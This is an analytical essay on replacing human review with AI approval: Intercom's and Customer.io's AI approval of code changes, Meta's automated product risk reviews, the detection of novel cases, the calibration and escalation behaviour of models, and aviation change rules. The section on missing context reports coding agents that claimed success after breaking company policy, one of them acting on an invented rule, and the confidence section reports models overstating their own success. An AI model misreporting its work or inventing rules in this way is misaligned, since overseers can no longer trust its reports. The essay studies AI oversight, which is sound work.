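*AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that software approves more than 19% of the company's pull requests without a human reviewer. Several AI agents each check one aspect of a change, such as whether it matches its description or creates a security risk. In a pilot with more than 100 changes, engineers reverted none that the AI had approved. In the first four weeks of wider use, Claude wrote another 497 changes that went live with only AI approval.

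Intercom reports that its engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on its servers) and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the part that users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom says the low rates come from AI-written code that its automated system had reviewed and approved, and concludes that its AI reviewer's standard is at least as high as people's was.

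These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Intercom says that AI agents drive over 93% of its pull requests, while software approves about 19%. Even if every automated approval went to an agent's change, people must have approved about four fifths of the agents' work. The low revert rate for AI-written code therefore mostly reflects changes that people approved. To compare approvers, Intercom would need separate figures for AI-written changes that software approved and similar ones that people approved.

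The comparison is also weak evidence about writers because engineers may give AI the routine jobs and keep the difficult ones. Intercom's AI reviewer adds further selection, since it does not approve large changes and prompts engineers to break them up. Small changes are easier to check and undo, but size is a poor measure of danger. North gives the example of a twelve-line database edit that locks a table of fifty million rows and takes the service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may be harmless.

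*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company. The researchers warn that the label marking code as AI-written may be applied more often to safer changes. They also point out that a growing volume of code dilutes the share of reverts. In their data, the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, while the number of all changes rose to 1.8 times. Counting reverts also misses flaws that nobody notices and mistakes that engineers fix with a new change.

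That company's reviewers did not gain the extra time that Vercel's did. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled even as AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, though they could not rule out a slower one. Automated approval frees time for difficult cases only if the volume of new code does not use up that time.

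### A fair comparison

A convincing test would take each change the software was ready to approve and randomly decide whether a person had to approve it too. Both groups would then contain the same mix of easy and hard changes, so any lasting difference in harm would come from the human review. The company would have to count each change in its assigned group, even if the change's author asked for an extra review. Otherwise, self-selection would affect the results, as it did at Vercel. Reviewers should also not know that the software had approved the change, because that might make them less careful.

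Meta has already shown that it can run this kind of experiment. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes into two groups. One group got the usual review. In the other, Meta assigned an additional, recommended reviewer to each change and warned authors who tried to release a change without a recommended reviewer's approval. Reviewers in this group wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The proportion of changes that ended below the high-risk limit was 9.56% higher than under the usual review, while the time from submission to release was only 0.45% longer.

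These results suggest closer review, but the experiment did not measure whether fewer changes caused incidents. The final risk score could fall without any reduction in harm, because authors may learn what lowers it without making the code safer. A trial of automated approval would need to count incidents, security flaws, exposed data and later repairs as well as reverts. Experts who did not know which group a change belonged to could also search a sample for flaws that had caused no visible trouble, such as the stale permission, which only a search like this would find.

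Such a trial would have to be large because harm is rare. Vercel found that 0.39% of reviewed low-risk changes were reverted. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, each group would need about 6,000 changes. For the same chance of detecting a doubling of an incident rate as low as RADAR's, each group would need about 700,000. At its busiest, RADAR could supply enough changes for both groups in about three months, but people would have to review half of them, and Meta built RADAR because human reviewers could not keep up. A smaller trial could measure reverts, repairs and hidden flaws, but it would probably miss a change in the rate of rare disasters.

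An easier but weaker alternative is to compare changes just below the risk limit with changes just above it. With the limit at the 50th percentile, a change at the 49th can go to the software while one at the 51st goes to a person, although their scores are almost equal. If harm rises or falls sharply at the limit, the type of approval is a likely cause, provided that the people writing the changes are not adjusting them to get under the limit. The result would apply only to changes near the limit, but a company needs to know about those before it relaxes the limit further.

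## Meta's automation of product risk reviews

A feature can cause harm even if its code works as intended. If Instagram let any adult message any thirteen-year-old, the mistake would be offering the feature, so RADAR, which looks for faults in code, would be unlikely to stop it. Before launching a new or changed feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, Meta conducts a separate risk review to assess whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false or toxic content. The outcome determines whether the feature may launch and what safeguards it needs first.

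### From reviewers to a questionnaire

For years, people did nearly all of Meta's product risk reviews. They debated how a feature might go wrong or be misused, and they had to approve every update before it went out to users. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents describing a different process. Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments and had already started, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

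In the new process, the team that built the feature fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has done this, then launches the feature. People no longer review projects by default. Product teams decide which projects get human review, such as those with new kinds of risk or those where the team wants advice. Meta was also considering automating reviews of youth risk, AI safety and what it calls integrity, which includes violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

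Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. If it conducted 30,000, automating 90% would mean 27,000 automated decisions a year.

### "Low-risk decisions"

When Burleigh (2025) asked Meta about the details for *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, the company neither confirmed nor denied them. A spokesperson said the company used technology for "low-risk decisions" and relied on human expertise for "novel or complex issues". Meta also told NPR that it audits the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, partly supported automating the reviews. She thought automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

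A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more features with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks, because the company would catch fewer problems before they affected users. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, since outsiders examine every Meta launch closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Meta's assurance is compatible with the 90% figure. Most reviews may well be routine, and even youth risk includes trivial cases, such as new wording on a help page for parents. But Meta has not published its definition of low risk, so nobody outside the company can check whether a launch meets it. Without a definition, Meta could also start calling decisions low-risk because its software can handle them.

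### Written rules and AI judgments

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said Meta had looked for decisions it could write down in advance for a system to apply. He gave the hypothetical example of data deletion rules that people write and software applies to a new product before a final human review. A case goes to a person if the automated review flags an issue or the rules don't cover the case.

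If the system works that way, much of it resembles Meta's advance approval of codemods. Someone decides once that, for example, products must delete a certain kind of data after 90 days, and software applies the decision to every product that stores such data. The approval is still automated, but no AI model has weighed the risk. Sherman could therefore be right that AI makes no risk decisions while NPR is right that most launches no longer get a human review by default.

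The difference matters because rules and judgments fail in different ways. An outsider can find gaps in a written rule by reading it, but someone has to test a model on many cases with known answers to find out how well it judges risk. The two are also hard to separate in practice. Suppose a rule requires human review of every feature that lets adults contact minors. Software can easily apply the rule to a new message button, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a game with a public scoreboard where players leave comments. If an AI model decides whether the scoreboard counts as contact, the model is deciding whether a human reviews the game, even though a person wrote the rule.

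In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the privacy group EPIC argue that a risk assessment has to consider who will use a product, in what social setting and for what unintended purposes. They say AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so it cannot identify new risks, and that a model trained on Meta's record would learn to approve whatever Meta approved before.

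The claim about new risks is too strong, because current models can reason about products they have never encountered. The point about Meta's record is better, because a model that learns from past approvals, or that Meta tests by how often it agrees with them, will treat them as correct. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with its chief ethicist, which is evidence against trusting Meta's human approvals as well as against copying them. EPIC proposes that regulators require risk assessments and that companies publish them, which would be useful whether people or software did the reviewing.

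### The team describes its own product

Whether a person reviews a case depends largely on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. That team wants to launch, and it also confirms at the end that it has met the requirements. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company mainly evaluates them on other things, including how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

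A truthful answer can still be misleading. For example, a team building a tool that suggests new people to message might be asked whether the product is aimed at minors. The team could truthfully answer no because the tool is for everyone, even though that includes thirteen-year-olds. The software would then apply the requirements for a general product.

A better model can't fully solve this. Suppose 500 launches in a year would seriously endanger minors, and for 100 of them the team's answers don't reveal the danger. An approver that sees only the answers can catch at most the other 400, or 80%, unless it sends cases to people for some other reason. Coding agents' permission checkers had a similar problem when the user's request left out the rule that mattered.

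Teams can also be sincerely wrong about what they have built. Meta told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* describes how this failed. From June 2018 to July 2019, when a child using an Android device started a group chat, the app did not check whether the other members were approved to chat with each other. Separate coding errors let unapproved people join video calls. An engineer describing the app before launch could honestly have written "approved contacts only", and a human or automated reviewer relying on that description would have had no reason to object.

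A description can also be accurate but fail to convey the danger. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described complaints from Meta employees about Muse, the company's new AI agent. One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to access notifications by default on Android phones. According to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026), Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents. It is unclear whether people or software reviewed Muse before launch, so the episode is not evidence against automated review. But a form that listed "access to notifications" would have been accurate, and a reader could easily have missed that notifications often contain the text of private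 messages.

Human reviewers also depended on product teams for information, but they could ask follow-up questions. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, published in March 2026, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of the paperwork. Protti presents this as a time saving, and much of it probably is, but an expert who collects the facts may also learn something the team didn't think to mention.

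The same technology could make self-description less of a problem. Protti writes that Meta's AI scans product proposals and looks for possible problems while engineers are still writing the code. If it also compared the code with the questionnaire, it could catch a team that reported collecting no location data but wrote code that collects it. Protti does not say whether Meta makes this comparison.

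Some fixed rules do not rely on the questionnaire. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta software that applies privacy requirements when programs access data. Such a rule could stop an advertising program from reading health records even if its developers had never mentioned health on a form. It would not help with the tool that suggests people to message, because the danger there comes from how people use the feature, not from a forbidden use of data.

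### Fewer reviewers and an AI first pass

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The company did not say how many, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) put the number at more than 100 and mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing product development. In a memo quoted in Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025), Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas. The remaining teams would focus on complex and high-impact work.

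One of the main arguments for automation is that it gives reviewers more time for difficult cases. Meta used at least some of the saved time to cut staff. The remaining reviewers could still have more time per case if their caseload fell by a larger percentage than their number, as it might have if software did take over 90% of reviews. Meta has not published how much either fell.

In March 2026, Protti described a larger role for AI than Sherman had. AI is now at the "core" of the programme and in most cases does "a first pass", while experts are "double checking for accuracy" and concentrating on the most novel and high-impact problems. This could mean that an expert confirms every AI decision before launch, in which case a person is in the loop and the main risk is automation bias. It could also mean that experts check a sample afterwards and most launches are approved automatically. Protti's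 stated goal of making manual processes "the fallback — not the default" fits the second interpretation better, but the text is ambiguous.

Protti also writes that "the results are clear", but gives no error rate for the AI or for the people who did the work before. Meta has not published how often experts overturn the AI's first pass, or what its audits of automated decisions have found. The company may have good figures, but without them outsiders can judge only the system's design, which depends heavily on the product teams' answers.

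### What regulators require

Meta cannot abolish these reviews. In 2019, after the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken an earlier privacy agreement, the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review, with a written record of the decision, before every new or modified product, service or practice. Products that present a material risk also need a detailed written report. The order's examples include completely new products, products directed to minors and products involving health, financial or biometric information.

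This list comes closest to a public definition of what Meta should not treat as low-risk, but the provisions on these reviews do not require a person to carry them out. Software could conduct the review and draft the report if it assessed the risks properly. The order instead requires higher-level checks. A compliance officer must send the chief executive a quarterly report on the risks, with a list of all privacy decisions, and an independent assessor must examine the whole programme every two years. The assessor may not rely mainly on assertions by Meta's management, so this check is stronger than a product team's word about its own work.

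The required review also covers less than Meta's own. The order concerns users' information, and the FTC uses "integrity" to mean protecting that information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta uses the word for its work on violent content and falsehoods. A feature that spread false rumours without misusing anyone's data could pass the required privacy review and still do harm.

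The FTC's experience is also a reason not to treat the old human process as a safe standard. The independent assessor's first report covered October 2020 to April 2021, well before the move to automation. The assessor found that the main elements of a privacy programme were in place but had gaps and weaknesses that called for "substantial additional work". The findings on privacy reviews are blacked out in the FTC's public version, so they can't serve as a baseline for the AI. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained.

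The European Union may be a partial exception to the automation. The documents NPR obtained indicate that decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. heise online's *Internal documents* attributes this to stricter EU rules such as the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to police harmful content more closely. The reported exception concerns who is in charge of these decisions and does not guarantee that a person in Dublin reads each case.

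### A comparison with content moderation

Meta is also handing AI decisions about whether posts break its rules, and it has published some figures on them. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that AI was handling about half of these reviews by June 2026, and that Meta wanted to raise this share to at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Meta reports that in its own tests these systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

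In November 2026, however, employees told the *Guardian* that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, adds that some of the remaining human teams had lost half their staff, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language, and 80% of cases are in English. An AI that made 13% fewer mistakes overall would be wrong in 8.7% of cases. It could reach that average by being wrong in 7% of English cases and 15.5% of the others, which would leave speakers of other languages much worse off. Meta would need to break down its figures by language to rule this out, and readers cannot tell from the employees' reports how common the errors are.

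Public failures are not always evidence about the new models either. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. The company later blamed automated security protections that had reacted to bursts of activity by an AI tool. If the company is right, the suspension was not caused by a language model misjudging a post.

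Even a good record in moderation would be weak evidence of how well Meta's automated product reviews work. A moderation model can examine the post itself, while a risk review may depend on a team's description of something that nobody has used yet. People whose posts are removed can also appeal, which gives Meta a steady supply of corrections. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human decisions in such appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A child who gets messages from a stranger through a new feature cannot appeal the feature's approval, and her parents are unlikely to know that a risk review approved it.

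## Recognising a case as novel or complex

Meta says it relies on human expertise for "novel or complex issues". A company that does this has to recognise such cases before a person has examined them. The phrase also conflates four properties that need different responses.

### Four properties in one phrase

A case may be unlike earlier ones, have many interacting parts, divide competent judges or carry high stakes. Each of these can occur without the others:

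- **High stakes.** An engineer changes one number in a login check, so that accounts lock after five wrong passwords instead of ten. The company has made such edits before and nobody objects, but typing 0 by mistake could lock out every user.
- **Unlike past cases.** A team writes its first page in a new programming language. The page shows the staff lunch menu, so it is simple and harmless.
- **Many interacting parts.** The quarterly update of an internal test dashboard involves twenty programs that depend on each other. The team knows the procedure, and a failure costs it a morning.
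- **Disagreement.** Someone removes a rarely used sort button from that dashboard. The edit is one familiar line with almost no risk, but half the reviewers would rather keep the button.

An unfamiliar case needs someone who can reason without precedents, while a complex one needs time and tests of how the parts work together. If competent people disagree, somebody with authority has to decide, because another reviewer would only add another opinion. High stakes justify extra checks even if the case is simple and familiar.

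The twelve-line permissions change is high-stakes, but its code is neither novel nor complex. Programs often keep answers in memory, and the edit is short. Reviewers who knew the rules on medical records would probably all reject it, but even a perfect detector of unusual or complicated code could let it through.

Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers, scores some of these properties separately. As Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, its AI approver first rates a change's complexity by its size and the number of components it crosses, and raises the rating if the change touches a dangerous area such as encryption. It considers tests and rollback plans only after setting this rating. Tests can make a complex change safer to approve without making it simpler. The system approves over 60% of pull requests, and Bates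 reports no production incidents after 500 approvals, though 500 is too few to show much when incidents are rare.

### Four ways to detect unfamiliar cases

The simplest detector measures how far a case lies from past ones. It takes a list of numbers that describe the case and produces a distance, which the company compares with a limit. Suppose that past changes to a program edited 30 lines on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, and touched 2 files, with a standard deviation of 1. One common distance counts how many standard deviations a new change lies from each average and combines the two:

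d = √[((lines − 30) / 15)² + ((files − 2) / 1)²]

| Change | Lines | Files | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions edit | 12 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Spelling corrections in documentation | 60 | 20 | 18.1 |

With a limit of 3, the detector sends the spelling corrections to a person and lets the permissions edit through. Adding a third number for whether a change touches access control would fix this example, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

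*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in image classifiers, where the measurements come from inside the model. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks barely distinguished pictures of dogs from familiar images, because its training had never required it to separate dogs from cats. Choosing the measurements that best detected one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at detecting other kinds.

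Another detector flags a case when the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label, is low. But the probabilities only compare the labels with each other and don't show whether any of them fits. A model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a dog. When Li and colleagues set the limit so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average over 60% of unfamiliar ones passed too. The method also raises false alarms about familiar images that are ambiguous.

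A company can also give a case to several models and flag it if their answers differ. This fails when the models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often that happens. If two approvers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful changes, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

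p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two approvers miss 10% and 5% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful changes will get past both. By one of the paper's measures, the average correlation between models' mistakes was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. Those correlations would raise the share that gets past both to 2.9% and 2.2%, so mixing families helps only a little. In the researchers' own data, the benefit was small by one measure and absent by another, partly because a more different model may also be less accurate. Even models from different companies can be near copies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

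Adding more models does not solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, far more than if their mistakes had been unrelated. Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of repeated attempts, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but repetition can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

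The last option is to train a separate model on examples of ordinary and unusual cases, so that it can estimate the probability that a new case is unusual. Li and colleagues trained one with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar images and cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar ones. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. A detector trained on leaked passwords might likewise spot the next leaked password but miss a new kind of privacy problem.

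### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A language model can also state how confident it is. Such statements are well calibrated if, for example, the model is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models to judge its own finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had newer models read values off charts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures and then let it try.

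| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging code | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Judging code | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Judging code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The conjectures are the closest to a novel case, and they produced one of the largest gaps. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the model picked only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours those where it overestimated itself. Its scores were still useful for ranking. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. A company could therefore use such scores to decide which changes people should examine first, but not to conclude that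 a change rated 90% safe has a 10% chance of causing harm.

Calibration is improving on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, whereas most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Calibration also varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer, while five did worse than someone would by guessing every answer and reporting each one as a guess.

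A model that is well calibrated on charts may not be when the evidence is hard to find. Sánchez also asked models questions about financial documents, first with only the relevant files in the folder and then with many irrelevant ones as well. All six models became less accurate, and four gave wrong answers more often, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A code change whose danger depends on a file elsewhere in the system is more like this test than the one with charts.

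The wording of the request also affects how confident the models are. Kaddour and colleagues found that the models gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, the models gave 45% of them that high a chance. However, the new wording lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally for good and bad solutions, so it became less confident but no better at telling them apart.

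### When models ask for help

An approver also has to act on its doubts. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, each with a hint and the hint's accuracy. The models could act on their own prediction or escalate to a person. By Chow's rule, if a mistake is four times as bad as having a person review the case, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. When the models weren't told how bad a mistake was relative to a review, the accuracy at which they escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some would have escalated most cases however good the hint was. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

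GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told the cost and allowed to reason for longer. A small model trained to work through the calculation step by step scored nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision missing from its training. But a novel case comes without an accuracy figure, and when the researchers removed the hint and its accuracy, the trained model made up a figure and its score dropped to about 84%.

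Other experiments suggest that instructions about risk have little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100, but the models abstained hardly more often. The models scored better when the researchers decided for them whether to answer, by comparing each model's stated confidence with the right threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that adding one line telling small open models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. When the required confidence was then raised from 50% to 90%, abstentions fell by less than one percentage point, when they should have risen. So even if its approver often escalates cases, a company can't assume that it escalates the right ones.

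*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models' stated confidence helps predict when they will abstain. But according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence is a better guide to whether a model will stick with an answer than to whether the answer is right.

The most accurate model is not necessarily the one that best avoids answering when it doesn't know. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on factual questions, at 79%. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions they did not answer correctly, at 4%; they declined or partially answered the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* partly attributes confident guessing to tests that count only correct answers, since a guess may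 earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

### What nobody told the system

Suppose two hospitals receive the same twelve-line permissions edit. One hospital lets doctors keep access for ten minutes after they lose permission, and the other requires access to end immediately. If the approver sees the code but not the hospitals' rules, a detector that uses only this material can't tell the two cases apart. This applies to all four detectors and to the model's stated confidence, however capable the model is. Sending both cases to a person helps only if that person knows the hospital's rule or asks someone who does.

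*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents in this position. They worked in business software that returned an error when their code was malformed but usually gave no warning when they broke a company policy. The agents almost always reported success. One acted on an invented rule that damaged LED boards must be stored in a fridge.

Models are better at noticing that they lack a fact when the question asks for it directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that a model could not answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models tended to report 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess among four options. A model should therefore be more likely to notice the missing hospital rule if asked "How soon must a doctor lose access?" than if asked "Is this change safe?" A company could require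 its approver to list and source each fact that a verdict depends on, and send the case to a person if a source is missing. The list may still omit the fact that matters, so the company would need to test this method on planted flaws.

Sometimes the missing fact is elsewhere in the code. At Customer.io, a developer wanted to send users' ID numbers and activity data to an external service, which stored everything it received. The edit used an existing object that also contained names and email addresses. Bates reports that the AI approver found these extra fields by looking up the object's definition, then passed the change to a person.

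### Routine steps that combine into harm

An approver can understand a change fully and still miss harm that depends on other changes. Suppose the medical company approves three in one month:

1. An error log starts to include the full text of failed requests, some of which contain patient details. Four engineers who are already allowed to see such details can read the log.
2. The company's 300 support staff get access to error logs so that they can answer customers faster.
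3. The company keeps logs for a year instead of a week.

If 200 failed requests a day contain patient details, the first change alone lets four authorised people read up to 1,400 of them. After all three changes, 300 people can read up to 73,000. The person approving the second change may think error logs still contain only harmless codes, and the person approving the third may consider only storage costs.

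Hossain and colleagues call this kind of failure cumulative, because it shows only when someone relates a step to earlier ones. They built a monitor for AI agents that records where each file's contents came from and who has access to it. Before each important action, the monitor compares the combined result with the user's restrictions. In scripted tests, it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of earlier steps.

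The monitor can also return "unknown" if its record is incomplete, so that missing evidence does not count as evidence of safety. Blocking every unknown case also stops some harmless work. When part of the record was withheld, agents completed only 76.7% of their harmless tasks.

For the three log changes, an approver would have to ask who could read which patient details after each one. Limiting the size of changes can make this harder, because an author may split one large change into ten small ones that each look routine.

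### Routine only if it qualifies

All the detectors have to recognise a danger that nobody may have described in advance. A company can make the task easier by defining what is routine and sending everything else to a person. A case would be routine only if it met three conditions:

1. **It belongs to a named class.** A program should be able to check membership, as with "updates this internal library to its next version". "Small" and "simple" are not classes.
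2. **The class has a sufficient record of past outcomes.** People should have searched a sample of past cases for hidden flaws, because a flaw like the stale permission causes no visible incident. The number of cases depends on how low a rate of harm the company wants to establish.
3. **The company has tested a way to undo it.** This includes consequences such as the disclosure of a medical record.

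The permissions edit fails the third condition even if similar edits have a perfect record, and so does giving support staff access to the logs. Neither case requires anyone to notice anything unusual. But a named class can still contain an exception. For example, "spelling corrections in documentation" would include mistakenly correcting "mg" to "g" in instructions for dosing a drug, so a better class would cover only documentation for developers.

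The reverse default treats a case as routine unless something flags it. Vercel's model does this when it labels a change low-risk because it found no evidence of risk. The table compares the two defaults on 10,000 changes. At Liu and colleagues' rounded rates for Meta, about 20 would be harmful, and flagging the riskiest 10% of changes would catch 8 of them. The figures for the stricter default rest on the assumption that 4,000 changes qualify as routine and that one of those is harmful. The table leaves out any further automated checks.

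| | Routine unless flagged | Routine only if it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Changes people review | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful changes among them | 8 | 19 |
| Harmful changes nobody reviews | 12 | 1 |
| Cost at $50 per review | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Harmful approvals if reviewers catch 50% | 16 | 10.5 |
| Harmful approvals if reviewers catch 20% | 18.4 | 16.2 |

If reviewers catch half the harmful changes under either default, the stricter one prevents 5.5 more harmful approvals for an extra $250,000, or about $45,000 each. That is a low price for changes that could expose patient records but a high one for changes to a lunch menu. However, reviewers with six times as much to read may well be less careful. If their catch rate fell from 50% to 20%, the company would pay the extra $250,000 and have 16.2 harmful approvals, compared with 16 under the looser default. The stricter default therefore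 makes sense only where the company has enough reviewers for it, which favours using it for the parts of the system where harm is severe or permanent.

The two defaults also differ in how soon a company learns that it has set them badly. If the named classes are too narrow, the queue grows and engineers complain within days, which can push the company to widen the classes before their record justifies it. If the flags miss a new kind of danger, nobody notices until it causes harm, if it ever does.

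## How aviation and medicine separate routine from safety-critical changes

European aviation law uses the stricter default, treating every change to a certified aircraft design as major unless it meets a legal definition of routine.

### Minor and major changes to an aircraft

Before an airliner can enter service, a regulator must certify that its design meets safety requirements. The manufacturer then keeps changing the design, from the seats to the flight-control software. In the current rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *21.A.90A Scope* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, operation or environmental impact, or on anything else that affects whether it is safe to fly.

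Since "appreciable" is vague, the agency's guidance lists conditions that make a change major. They include new methods of proving that the design complies, altered operating limits, and any effect on a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Any code change to the two most critical classes of software is also normally major, except changing a number within a range that the manufacturer has already verified. Even that change is major if it meets one of the other conditions.

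The guidance also lists a change to a security control between a closed computer system and a more open one as an example of a major change. By analogy, the twelve-line edit to the permissions service would be major because of what the service protects.

EASA can approve both major and minor changes. An approved design organisation, a company whose staff and procedures EASA has vetted, can also classify changes and approve the minor ones itself. An authorised person must accept each classification, and the company must keep records that EASA can sample. If the company is unsure of a classification, it should ask EASA. A person therefore still decides on each minor change, but at the company instead of the regulator. A software company, by contrast, may remove the human decision altogether when it labels a change low-risk.

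Since 2019, design organisations have also been able to approve certain major changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) justifies this by experience with the earlier privileges and a wish to reduce administrative work. EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* restricts the privilege to changes that are similar to those the agency has already approved for the same company and use the same method of proving compliance. The agency must have rated the company's recent performance as at least medium and the likelihood of an undetected failure to comply as low. Changes to a critical part whose failure alone could be catastrophic are among those ineligible regardless of the company's record. Meta's runbooks also qualify through their record, but Meta, which benefits from faster approval, sets the standard and judges whether a runbook has met it.

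### The Boeing 737 MAX

A rule based on the harm a failure could cause works only if someone estimates that harm correctly and revises the estimate when the design changes. Both steps went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

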